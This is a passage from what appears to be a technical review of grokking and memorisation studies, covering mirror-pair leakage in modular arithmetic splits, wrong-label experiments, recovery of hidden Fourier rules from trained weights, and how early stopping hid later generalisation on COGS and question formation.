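The calculation is most useful for middling scores. Verma's collapsed network, trained on half the table modulo 97, ended at 46%, which it could have reached by storing the training answers and reusing them for their mirror pairs. Varma and colleagues' run that stayed at about 55% trained on only 12% of its table, so mirrors can explain at most a small part of its score. Mirrors alone also can't explain a score near 100% on a random half split, since about half the held-out pairs have no mirror in the training set.

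*Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses a "disjoint-pair" split to prevent memorisation of pairs, but the split does not keep mirror pairs together. It shuffles the 9,409 ordered pairs and cuts them in half. No ordered pair is in both halves, but about half the test pairs (a, b) still have their mirror (b, a) in training.

Some networks' architecture forces them to give the same output for both pairs in a mirror. The network in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) first adds the embeddings of the two numbers, so its output for (a, b) and (b, a) is identical. With half the table used for training, such a network would score at least about 50% on validation as soon as it had fitted its training pairs.

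*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) speeds up generalisation by adding the mirror of every training pair to the training set. If researchers do this after a random split and leave the test set unchanged, they copy test examples into the training set.

### Whether networks use the mirrors

A network may not work like the lookup table, even if its score is compatible with one. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) checked how often a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. Even for pairs in the training set, the network did not treat the two orders alike until it generalised. Before then, it had stored answers to particular ordered pairs and made little use of their mirrors.

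*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) found the opposite in a transformer trained on addition modulo 61. The training set was a random 33% of the table, so about a third of the 2,494 held-out pairs had their mirror in training. In eight of ten runs, the network got 90% of those mirrored pairs right by update 520. Accuracy on the other held-out pairs typically reached 10% only around update 1,800 and 90% around update 5,400. Between updates 560 and 700, overall held-out accuracy was 27% to 34%, while the lookup table with mirrors would score about 34%.

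The two experiments differ in modulus and training method, and it isn't clear which difference matters. In either case, an easy remedy is to score separately the held-out pairs whose mirrors are not in the training set, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do. A lookup table that also uses mirrors would score at chance on those pairs.

Mirror pairs can only have a special role if a network represents a number the same way in both positions. Some simple networks have separate sets of inputs for the first and second numbers. In these networks, 12 in first place and 12 in second place start out as unrelated symbols, so 30 + 12 is no closer to 12 + 30 than to 13 + 29.

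Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, used a network of this kind for addition modulo 53. It generalised when trained on half of the full table. After they removed the mirror duplicates, test accuracy peaked at 85% when the network was trained on half of the remaining pairs, and it generalised only when trained on 80% of them. The loss of mirror pairs is unlikely to have caused this drop, because the network has separate inputs for the two numbers. Removing the duplicates also cut the training set from about 1,404 examples to about 715 and left it lopsided, since the smaller number always came first and 0 appeared in second place only in 0 + 0.

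### Keeping both members on one side

Tian and colleagues changed the split of the modulo-97 table so that both members of every mirror pair fell on the same side, with 4,705 examples on one side and 4,704 on the other. They kept the two-layer transformer, optimiser and training set size from their random-split run, where training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 1,000 and validation accuracy rose much later. With the same-side split, validation accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 epochs, and validation loss did not fall. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and different splits.

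They had looked for such a case because of a geometric theory of grokking. For any set of examples, the settings of a network's weights that give a loss below a chosen limit form a low-loss region, so the training set and the validation set each have one. Training first moves the network into the training set's region, and further training may move it into the part that both regions share. According to the theory, a delayed rise in validation accuracy requires the two regions to overlap but differ substantially. If they nearly coincide, a network that fits the training set generalises at once.

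Nobody can measure regions in so many dimensions, so Tian and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They trained networks on xʸ modulo 1997 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using only the first n numbers as inputs. As n grew from 97 to 1,997, the runs that only memorised disappeared, and more runs learned both halves together. The theory predicts this, but so would almost any account in which more data makes generalising easier.

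### Lost leakage or too little information

The same-side split removes the leakage between training and validation, but it also reduces the number of separate facts in training from about 3,540 to about 2,380. Either change may explain why the network failed.

Tian and colleagues favour the second explanation and support it with two series of runs. In one they shrank the training set of a random split. In the other they trained on half the table and varied the share of mirror pairs that stayed together.

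| Split | Share of the table for training | Mirror pairs kept together | Share of the table covered | Complete delayed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45% | about half | 70% | yes |
| Random | 40% | about half | 64% | no |
| Controlled | 50% | 60% | about 70% | yes |
| Controlled | 50% | 70% | 65% | no |
| Controlled | 50% | 100% | 50% | no |

In both series, the rise appears between about 65% and 70% coverage, although the training sets differ in size. The paper lists 68% coverage for the split with 60% kept together, but half the table with that share kept together gives 70%, which brings the two series into closer agreement. A critical dataset size counted in ordered pairs would not account for the rise across the controlled splits, because they all have the same number of pairs.

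The rise in validation accuracy returned gradually as the share of mirror pairs kept together fell from 100% towards 70%. Part of that improvement could be leakage, because at 70%, about 30% of the held-out pairs again have their mirror in training. A network that exploited mirrors could score about 30% without any other progress. Scoring held-out pairs with a mirror in training separately from those without one would show whether leakage contributed.

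Runs with more data give a cleaner test, because if leakage were essential, a same-side split would fail however large the training set was. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained on same-side splits modulo 61. With 33% of the table, or 622 separate facts, their single run did not generalise within 15,000 updates. With 55%, or about 1,040 facts, all ten runs ended with validation accuracy of about 99% or higher.

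Their random split with 33% of the table can be compared with the larger same-side split because both contained about 1,030 separate facts. Accuracy on held-out pairs without a training mirror passed 10% around update 1,800 for the random split and 1,900 for the same-side split, so the number of separate facts seems to determine when the rise begins. It does not determine the whole curve, because the same-side runs reached 90% at about update 7,600, compared with 5,400 for the random split, even though their training set was two-thirds larger.

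Late generalisation also occurs when the table contains each unordered pair only once. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) trains a two-layer network on 70% of the 703 unordered pairs in addition modulo 37. Validation accuracy still rises sharply and late, to nearly 100%. A delayed rise on a random split is therefore not evidence that mirror pairs caused it.

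A network can also generalise from about half the facts. Nanda and colleagues' network did so from a random 30% of its table, which covers about 51% of the table counting mirror pairs, almost the same share as Tian and colleagues' same-side split. It was trained with weight decay, unlike Tian and colleagues' networks. On S5, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes to training. A same-side run with weight decay might well generalise from half of the modulo-97 table. A longer run without weight decay might too, since the original division network needed far more than 150,000 steps.

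The experiment therefore shows that the split can determine whether a network generalises under given settings, but it is weak evidence that leakage caused earlier networks' high validation scores.

### Learning the symmetry

Commutativity is also part of the rule the network has to learn, and some researchers think learning it is the main step. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, divide training into three stages: memorisation, acquisition of the task's symmetries, and organisation of the embeddings into a simple geometric shape. They place generalisation in the second stage, before the embeddings form circles.

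For addition, they track commutativity and associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). If P is the network's probability distribution over answers for (a, b) and Q is its distribution for (b, a), the violation of commutativity is

violation = ½ [Σ P ln(P/Q) + Σ Q ln(Q/P)],

where each sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In 20 runs of each task, checkpoints that had reached perfect test accuracy had lower violations than those that had not, with a soft boundary between them.

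That association is weak evidence of a cause. A network that answers every pair correctly gives the same answer to both members of a mirror pair, so the violation has to be low once the network has generalised, whatever caused it to generalise. Tan and Huang's observation that the two orders come to agree only when the network generalises is weak evidence for the same reason.

Hwang and Park also added the violation to the training loss. This made networks generalise sooner, and it worked better than penalties that pushed the embeddings directly towards a simple shape. In a two-layer network trained on 80% of the addition table without weight decay, the time to generalise fell by a factor of up to 100.

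The penalty raises the same question as the same-side split, because it also supplies information. If 30 + 12 is held out, a network that has stored the answer to 12 + 30 and must treat the two sums alike receives the held-out answer. Adding the mirrors would raise the coverage in that experiment from 80% to 96%, which by Kataria's formula would cut training time by only about 30%, so extra mirrors alone cannot explain a hundredfold reduction. Associativity links many more entries of the table than commutativity does, so the penalties can supply much of the rule itself. The intervention shows that building in the symmetry helps, but not whether an ordinary network generalises because it has found the symmetry first.

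Coverage may also explain why symmetric operations tended to need less data in the experiments of Power and colleagues, since a random 30% of a symmetric table gives the answers to about half of it. They suggest that a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring the positions of its inputs, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Subtraction also has related entries, since a − b = c implies b − a = −c, but a network can use them only if it has learned which numbers are negatives of each other.

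### Loss spikes and Fourier peaks without generalisation

The same-side runs also test two supposed signs that generalisation is coming. One is a series of sudden spikes in training loss, known as slingshots. Thilak and colleagues had reported that grokking occurs almost only near the onset of such spikes. Tian and colleagues saw similar spikes in the same-side runs, where validation accuracy never rose in 150,000 epochs. Thilak and colleagues had already found spikes without grokking on other datasets, but here only the split had changed.

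The other sign is Fourier structure, which progress measures use to track the growth of the rotation procedure. Tian and colleagues examined how strongly each frequency contributed to the connection between the network's neurons and its answers. A few frequencies stood out in the same-side network, though far less than in the network that had generalised. They conclude that the measure is misleading here because it suggests slight progress where validation accuracy shows none.

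The evidence against Fourier measures is less decisive than the evidence against spikes. The failed network's peaks were weak enough to distinguish it from the successful one, so a researcher who checked the peaks' strength, not just their presence, would not have been misled. The peaks could also reflect real but slow progress towards rotation, which a longer same-side run might reveal.

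## Arithmetic with wrong labels: memorisation that the accuracy gap does not show

A network can memorise more than a thousand answers and still have an accuracy gap of zero. Researchers can detect this memorisation by giving some training examples random answers before training starts. The network can match those answers only by memorising them, as in the random-label experiments on photographs. The share it matches therefore directly measures memorisation, if researchers score those examples separately from the correctly labelled (clean) ones. With an addition table, researchers also know the correct answer to every mislabelled example, so they can check whether the network gives that answer or the random one.

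### Zero and negative gaps

The group behind the polynomial experiments had earlier studied wrong labels in addition. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on half of the table modulo 97, about 4,704 pairs, and gave 35% of them random answers. Training accuracy counts agreement with the given answers, right or wrong, so

training accuracy = 0.65 × (accuracy on clean examples) + 0.35 × (share of random answers matched).

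Without weight decay, training and test accuracy were both close to 100%. The gap was near zero, although the network had memorised most of about 1,650 random answers. With a weight decay of 15, test accuracy was near 100%, but training accuracy settled near 65%, a gap of about −35 points. This network gave the correct sums for the mislabelled examples, which counted as errors against the wrong training labels. With a weight decay of 5, the network memorised only some of the random answers.

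The table shows idealised figures for three kinds of network. The first kind appeared when there were more wrong labels or fewer training examples.

| Network | Clean examples | Random answers matched | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only memorises | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 99 |
| Memorises and generalises | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Only generalises | 100% | 1% | 65% | 100% | −35 |

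The gap depends on which answers count as right. If researchers score the training pairs against the true sums instead, the last two rows swap gaps. The network that memorises and generalises gets 65% of its training pairs right, for a gap of −35 points, and the network that only generalises has a gap of zero.

With weight decay, training had two stages. The network first reached high training and test accuracy, as in ordinary grokking. It then lost the wrong answers it had memorised, so training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, which would usually look like a fault. Early stopping could easily miss this second stage, because validation accuracy is already close to 100% and has little room to improve.

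When weight decay was increased further, to 20, test accuracy reached 100% and training accuracy levelled off near 65%, but both then fell to chance as the weights shrank towards zero. In the late collapse of Prakash and Martin's networks, by contrast, training accuracy stayed at 100%.

These results come from a network trained to minimise squared error, with neurons that square their inputs. With the more common cross-entropy loss, Doshi and colleagues needed much more regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions), and negative gaps appeared only in a narrow range of weight decay.

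In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with cross-entropy loss on 80% of the table modulo 113, with 10% of the labels random. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the clean and random labels but got none of the test pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it scored almost 100% on all three groups. The gap between training and test accuracy fell from 100 points to about zero, even though both networks had memorised practically all of the roughly 1,000 random labels. At a weight decay of 0.0005, the network generalised without fitting the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed.

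### Finding the neurons that memorise

The rotation procedure for modular addition needs weights that form waves, whereas stored answers have no reason to. Doshi and colleagues used this to look for memorisation inside the network. Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. If sₖ is the share of a list's total power in component k of its Fourier transform, the inverse participation ratio is

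IPR = Σ sₖ².

It is 1/97 if every component has the same power, and rises towards 1 as the power concentrates in fewer components. A neuron's score is the average of this value over its three lists.

In the network without weight decay, the neurons formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, in both directions:

- **Lowest scores first:** the network matched fewer and fewer of the random answers, but its accuracy on test pairs and clean training pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy fell to about 65%.
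- **Highest scores first:** test accuracy fell, while the network went on matching most of the random answers.

In the second experiment, accuracy on the clean examples fell sooner than the share of random answers the network matched. If the network had stored the clean and random answers in the same way, the two measures should have fallen together. It must therefore have used the rule for at least some of the clean examples, which training accuracy alone could not have shown.

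The two groups of neurons push the network's output on each mislabelled example towards different answers. Doshi and colleagues found two peaks in this output, one at the randomly assigned answer and one at the true sum. The peak at the assigned answer was higher without weight decay, and the peak at the true sum was higher with strong weight decay. In the network with a weight decay of 5, removing high-scoring neurons, which implement the addition rule, made the network match more of the assigned answers because the rule no longer outweighed them.

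A network can match few of the random answers and still contain memorising neurons. Weight decay replaced most of these neurons with wave-like ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left them in place but reduced their influence on the answer. Both methods could produce a negative gap.

### A rule that the network's answers hide

Low test accuracy can also fail to show what a network has learned. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the 6,384 training examples had correct labels, or 10% of the full table. The networks performed poorly on unseen pairs.

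Liu and Lu then changed the weights of the trained networks without further training. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in all three of its lists. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the labels were wrong. A second network, built from everything the filter had removed, still matched most of the wrong labels but performed poorly on unseen pairs.

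Liu and Lu point out that the outputs of the two parts do not add up to the output of the original network, because its neurons output zero for any negative input. They also note that the filter requires the analyst to know that waves matter for this task.

Removing whole neurons worked much less well than filtering them. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by IPR and also by the largest contribution a neuron could make to any answer, a measure that needs no knowledge of waves. Removing neurons by either ranking gave similar improvements on addition, mostly when few labels were wrong. Filtering the remaining neurons still gave lower test accuracy than filtering the whole network. The rule was therefore spread across neurons that also helped to memorise, whereas in the network of Doshi and colleagues, largely different neurons handled the rule and the memorisation. The two studies used different activation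 functions and losses, and either difference could explain the contrast.

A transformer showed the same effect, but more weakly. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, the share of wrong labels the model matched fell from 100% to 36.8%, and test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

### Does a recovered rule count as learned?

A network that fails on unseen sums has not learned to add, if we judge it by its answers. The filter shows that someone who knows what to look for can use its weights to build a network that adds. But the rule may come from the analyst, with the network supplying only numbers.

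In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks of 256 neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, with 30% of the labels wrong. Their validation accuracy was 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then read one frequency and three phases (the positions where the waves start) from each neuron and replaced all the weights with ideal waves that had those values. Validation accuracy rose to 95.8%, averaged over 15 networks. As a control, Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, and accuracy was about 1%, so the procedure does not produce addition by itself.

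In neurons with clear waves, the phase of the output weights was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, which makes the neuron respond to a + b. In networks trained on subtraction, Liu and Lu found that the output phase matched the difference between the input phases. The analyst supplies the shape of the waves, but the trained weights determine whether the phases are added or subtracted.

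Some of the recovered accuracy comes from Swaroop's procedure rather than the network, because the procedure gives every wave the same height, however weak it was originally. This mattered most early in training, when training accuracy had just reached 99% and validation accuracy was near zero. With the best-performing combination of wave shapes, networks rebuilt from that point scored roughly 68% to 85%, depending on the share of wrong labels. When Swaroop kept the heights and offsets that the networks had learned, the scores were 37% to 63%.

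The random-weight control also leaves a more general objection unresolved. Suppose that a lookup table stores the training answers, 80% of them wrong. Of its entries, 20% agree with a + b, while fewer than 1% agree with a rival rule such as a + b + 1. An informed analyst could therefore recover the rule from the table, even though the table has not learned to add, so recoverability is too weak a test of whether a network has learned the rule. The filter is better evidence than that comparison because it does not use the training answers and treats every neuron alike. However, random weights contain no trace of the training data, so they can't show how much of the rule a network might retain merely by storing examples.

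Extraction can also fail on a network that has learned the task, if the analyst assumes the wrong form for the solution. Swaroop trained networks with a different activation function, tanh, which reached 99.6% validation accuracy. The rebuilt versions scored only 0.8%, because the trained networks' phases followed a slightly different relation from the one assumed.

Methods that don't require selecting frequencies assume less about the rule, and they give some independent support. Liu and Lu replaced the activation function of their trained networks with either squaring or a function that outputs zero for positive inputs. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved while the networks matched fewer wrong labels, so the change damaged the memorised answers but not the rule.

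In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for correct answers inside a transformer trained on ordinary four-digit addition with 5% wrong labels. They passed the values from its intermediate layers directly to its output layer, a technique called the logit lens, and read off the first digit of the answer. On mislabelled sums that the network had memorised, an intermediate layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%, so the network was still working out part of the correct sum before it gave the wrong answer.

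The evidence supports the claim that these networks contain an organised form of the rule and that memorised answers override it, but not the claim that they can add. The poor test score is the relevant fact for a user who needs right answers, but the hidden rule also matters to a researcher deciding whether to continue training or increase the weight decay.

### Wrong labels learned first

In the first epochs of training on modular addition, Liu and Lu's networks matched wrong labels sooner than correct ones. This happened with several training methods, and the difference was larger when fewer labels were wrong. A common argument for early stopping on mislabelled data assumes the opposite order, that networks fit regular examples before irregular ones, so a network that stops early will have learned the pattern and not the mistakes.

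Wang and colleagues confirmed that the loss on wrong labels falls faster at first and proposed an explanation. In a correct addition table, every answer appears exactly once in each row and each column. Two clean examples that share a number in the same position therefore never share an answer. A random answer can coincide with others in its row or column, and when two examples share both a number and an answer, training on one also helps with the other. For a full table modulo p in which a share α of the labels is random, the expected number of such coincidences is

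clean example: 2α(1 − 1/p),

mislabelled example: 2(1 − 1/p).

With p = 113 and 10% random labels, a mislabelled example has about 2 helpful neighbours and a clean one about 0.2. The calculation applies only to the start of training, when the weights are small. It fits Liu and Lu's observation that the difference is larger when fewer labels are wrong.

Liu and Lu also report the effect on images of handwritten digits, but these figures are weak evidence. With 5% wrong labels, a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one epoch and only 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that names the right digit 2.86% of the time names a wrong digit the other 97.14% of the time. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it would match 97.14 / 9 = 10.8% of them by chance, without having memorised anything. The same calculation gives 10.8% for their run with 20% wrong labels,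 where they report 10.75%. By the second epoch, the network was far better on correct labels.

On modular addition, accidental matches would stay below 1%, so they cannot explain why networks fit the wrong labels first. Early stopping does not help on this task. The networks fitted all their training labels quickly, and test accuracy improved substantially only much later, so stopping before they memorised the wrong labels would also mean stopping before they learned to add. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, and they argue that the effect would weaken or disappear with small batches.

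The four-digit transformer of Du and colleagues behaved as the usual argument predicts. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers in training. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. Stopping in time would have avoided this, but validation accuracy was little help in deciding when to stop, because it was still near 100% at the end of training. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, scored against both the correct and the wrong answers, showed the change clearly. Whether early stopping protects against wrong labels therefore depends on the task and the training method.

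### A random suffix as a measure of memorisation

Wrong labels interfere with the task, because each one competes with the rule for the same answer. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, left all the answers correct and added something extra to memorise. Their task comes from biology, where the Needleman–Wunsch method compares two sequences by filling in a table of scores. The inputs were two strings of five letters from A, C, G and T, and the network had to produce the full table of 6 × 6 scores. The edges start at 0 and fall by 5 per step. Every other entry follows the rule

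M(i, j) = max{M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 5, M(i, j−1) − 5},

where s is 5 if the two letters match and −4 if they don't. If both strings begin with A, for example, the first inner entry is the largest of 5, −10 and −10, which is 5. The network's answer counted only if all 36 entries were right.

So and colleagues attached four random bits to each training answer and kept them fixed throughout training. The network could learn the table from the rule, but it could only memorise the suffix. They recorded three accuracies: A_T for the tables of training examples, A_R for the random suffixes of the same examples, and A_V for the tables of unseen examples. The difference

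G = A_T − A_R

shows how far the network's success on training tables exceeds its memorisation of arbitrary bits.

With few training examples, A_T and A_R rose together while A_V stayed near zero, as expected from pure memorisation. With more examples, the network learned the 36-entry tables before the four-bit suffixes. Storing a table should be harder than storing four bits, so the rule must have helped the network fit the training tables. When validation accuracy first rose, G rose with it and roughly equalled it. The network was therefore learning the rule while it was still memorising.

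The match between G and A_V breaks down later in training. A simple model shows why. Suppose that the rule gives the right table for a share A_V of training examples, that memorisation independently does so for a share A_R, and that either is enough. Then

A_T = A_V + A_R − A_V × A_R,

G = A_V × (1 − A_R).

While A_R is small, G is close to A_V. Once the network has learned the rule, A_T stays near 100% while A_R continues to rise, so G shrinks even though validation accuracy remains high. By the end of training, G can be near zero whether the network has memorised everything without learning the rule or has learned the rule and also memorised every suffix. G is informative only as validation accuracy begins to rise.

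Suffix accuracy is also only a rough measure of how much of the tables a network has memorised. A four-bit suffix is much less to store than a table of scores, and So and colleagues do not treat suffix accuracy as an exact estimate. But it does show memorisation that the accuracy gap does not show. With large training sets, training and validation accuracy on the tables rose almost together, so the gap stayed small while the network was memorising thousands of arbitrary suffixes.

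### When more data slows generalisation

In Kataria's runs on modular arithmetic, networks generalised sooner with more data. On the alignment task, So and colleagues trained networks on 200 to 100,000 examples, without the suffix, for at most 50,000 updates of 160 examples each. Networks needed the fewest updates to reach 98% validation accuracy at an intermediate dataset size, and more with larger datasets. This pattern held for several network depths and batch sizes. On three-digit multiplication, more data reduced the number of updates at first and then made little difference.

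The slowdown appears when training time is counted in updates; counted in passes through the data, larger datasets were faster, as usual. A full run of 50,000 updates makes 8,000 passes through 1,000 examples but only 80 through 100,000. The averages also leave out runs that never reached 98%, which can make dataset sizes with many failed runs look faster than they are. This bias should matter most for small datasets, where generalisation is least reliable.

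So and colleagues looked for an explanation in a simpler task called Rule 90. It starts with a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, and produces new rows in which a cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1 in the row before. When the rows are evenly random, knowing only one neighbour does not help predict the result. In a small sample, chance imbalances make single neighbours slightly predictive, which may give the network an easier start. These imbalances shrink as the dataset grows.

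To test this, they trained networks on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. If about 70% of cells are 1, a cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 1 only about 30% of the time, so a single neighbour is a useful clue. With larger datasets, these networks needed far fewer updates to reach 98% accuracy on ordinary random rows than networks trained on ordinary random rows did. In a second test, with 2,000 examples, removing the chance clues from the first step made networks fit their training data more slowly on average.

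Both changes also altered other properties of the inputs, so neither isolates the effect of the clues. In the alignment task, So and colleagues did not measure such clues. Suffixes in that task took longer to memorise when the dataset was larger, so another possible cause is that each example is harder to store when there are more of them.

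## Sentence parsing and question formation: early stopping that hid later generalisation

A network can keep learning after its validation accuracy has reached 100%. On two tasks that use artificial English sentences, researchers stopped training early and concluded that transformers could not learn the rules, but many transformers did learn them when trained for longer. In the division run, a patience of about 200 evaluations would have kept training going long enough, because validation accuracy eventually rose. On the sentence tasks, validation accuracy was already close to 100%, and the later progress was visible only on out-of-distribution examples.

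### Two tasks with a harder test set

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, trained networks to translate English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that record who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the right answer is

∗cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from 0, and the star marks a noun with "the". The formula describes an eating event, x₂, in which the hedgehog is the eater and the cake is the thing eaten. Fixed grammar rules produce both the sentences and their formulas, so each sentence has one right answer. An output counts as correct only if it matches that answer exactly.

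Kim and Linzen used 24,155 examples for training, 3,000 in-distribution examples for validation and another 3,000 for testing. The generalisation set has a further 21,000 examples, 1,000 for each of 21 gaps deliberately left in the training data. Eighteen of the gaps are lexical, meaning that the word and the structure both appear in training, but never together. In training, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject, but the generalisation set includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three gaps are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the table" describe only objects in training, so the structure of "The cake on the table burned" is new. The other two involve deeper nesting than any training sentence has.

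The second task is question formation, with a dataset by McCoy and colleagues. The network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. Two rules fit the training data, as these examples from Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, illustrate:

| Statement | Word-order rule: move the first auxiliary | Sentence-structure rule: move the main auxiliary |
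|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training and validation questions come only from statements on which the two rules agree, like the one in the first row. A network that has learned the word-order rule, a shortcut, can therefore score 100% on both sets. The generalisation set contains only statements like the one in the second row. Half of the 100,000 training examples are statements of both kinds that the network only has to copy. Training therefore includes statements of the second kind, but never requires the network to turn one into a question. Linguists call learning the sentence-structure rule from such data hierarchical generalisation.

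Researchers usually score the generalisation set only on the first word of the question. Each statement in the set contains two different auxiliaries, so the sentence-structure rule scores 100%, a random choice between the two auxiliaries scores about 50%, and the word-order rule scores 0%. A score near zero is evidence that a network consistently follows the word-order rule. A high score is weaker evidence for the sentence-structure rule than a high exact-match score would be, because a network gets full credit for the right first word even if it gets the rest of the question wrong.

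### Removing early stopping on COGS

All of Kim and Linzen's networks scored between 96% and 99% on the in-distribution test set, but their transformer averaged 35% on the generalisation set. Its accuracy on the structural gaps was zero or close to it. A transformer with five times as many weights did no better. Kim and Linzen concluded that the models they tested could not reach high accuracy on COGS, and suggested that doing so would take a network with a stronger built-in bias towards sentence structure.

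They had used early stopping on the in-distribution validation loss, evaluating every 500 steps with a patience of 5. Training therefore ended after 2,500 steps without improvement, or about 13 passes through the training set at their batch size.

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the generalisation set rose from 35% to 65%. They then fixed the learning rate, changed how the network scales its embeddings, and turned off label smoothing, which discourages very confident answers. Their best retuned model reached 81% after 50,000 steps. About 30 of the 46 points of improvement came from longer training alone.

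The early-stopped result also depended on the random seed and the type of graphics processor. When Csordás and colleagues changed the seed in the original code from 1 to 2, accuracy on the generalisation set fell to 2.5%.

Validation accuracy did not help to choose between the retuned networks either. In the table below, the COGS networks differ in how they scale the values for words and positions. In the other task, SCAN, networks turn commands such as "jump twice" into action sequences such as "JUMP JUMP". The answers in its training set have at most 26 symbols, and those in its generalisation set are longer.

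| Task | Network | Validation accuracy | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | No scaling | 100% | 62% |
| COGS | Word values scaled up | 100% | 78% |
| COGS | Position values scaled down | 100% | 80% |
| SCAN | Standard transformer | 100% | 30% |
| SCAN | Same weights in every layer | 100% | 21% |
| SCAN | Relative positions | 100% | 72% |
| SCAN | Same weights and relative positions | 100% | 100% |

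A network with relative positions uses the distance between two symbols instead of their absolute places in the sequence. This matters a lot for answers longer than any in training but doesn't affect validation accuracy on short ones.

A network that got every lexical example in COGS right and every structural one wrong would score 18/21, or 86%, so an accuracy of 81% does not show that a network has learned to combine structures. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical forms' notation that strongly influence accuracy, and argues that they cast doubt on COGS as a test of whether networks can work out meanings.

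Longer training helped on some other tasks too. On PCFG, where networks carry out list operations such as copying and reversing, Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 passes instead of the 25 in earlier work. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on longer sequences and from 72% to 87% on new combinations of operations.

Neither longer training nor retuning solved every task. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, in which networks turn questions, mostly about films, into database queries. On the three hardest CFQ splits, the best networks of Csordás and colleagues averaged 20% accuracy, compared with 19% in the original work. Poor generalisation on these splits probably has causes other than early stopping.

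### When loss and accuracy rise together

Even a validation set of harder examples can mislead researchers if they monitor its loss instead of its accuracy. Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy on the generalisation set both rose during training on COGS and on one of the hard CFQ splits. On the in-distribution validation set for COGS, loss fell as accuracy rose, as expected.

To find the cause, they divided the CFQ test examples into those the network answered correctly at some point in training and those it never answered correctly. Loss fell towards zero on the first group but rose on the second by more than enough to outweigh the fall.

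This is possible because the loss on a single example cannot go below zero but has no upper limit. In an invented case, treat each answer as a single choice and suppose that the network gives these probabilities to the right answers:

| Checkpoint | Examples answered correctly | Examples answered wrongly | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30%, each with probability 0.8 | 70%, each with probability 0.1 | 30% | 1.68 |
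| Late | 60%, each with probability 0.99 | 40%, each with probability 0.0001 | 60% | 3.69 |

Accuracy and loss both double. The network now assigns higher probability to all its answers, including the wrong ones, so each wrong answer adds 9.2 to the total loss instead of 2.3. Early stopping on this loss would keep the earlier, less accurate checkpoint.

On PCFG, the test loss rose and then fell, while accuracy rose throughout. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend using accuracy rather than loss for early stopping and tuning.

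More recent evidence supports this advice for choosing a checkpoint, but less clearly for deciding when to stop. *Don't stop me now* compares the two uses on 26 datasets of tabular data and two of images. For each run, the study measures how far the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint falls short of the best in the whole run, as a percentage of that best. The table gives the shortfall that 95% of runs did not exceed, for networks trained with cross-entropy loss:

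| Data | Score monitored | Checkpoint chosen after a full run | Early stopping with patience 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Validation loss | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Tabular | Validation accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Images | Validation loss | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Images | Validation accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |

On images, accuracy was much better both for choosing a checkpoint and for deciding when to stop training. On tabular data, it was slightly better for choosing a checkpoint but slightly worse for deciding when to stop. One likely reason it was worse for stopping is that accuracy changes in steps and often ties with its previous best, and a tie counts against the patience limit. The study did not include transformers or language tasks, and its validation examples were in-distribution, so it does not show what to monitor on COGS. But it does show that a metric that works well for ranking checkpoints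 can work poorly for deciding when to stop.

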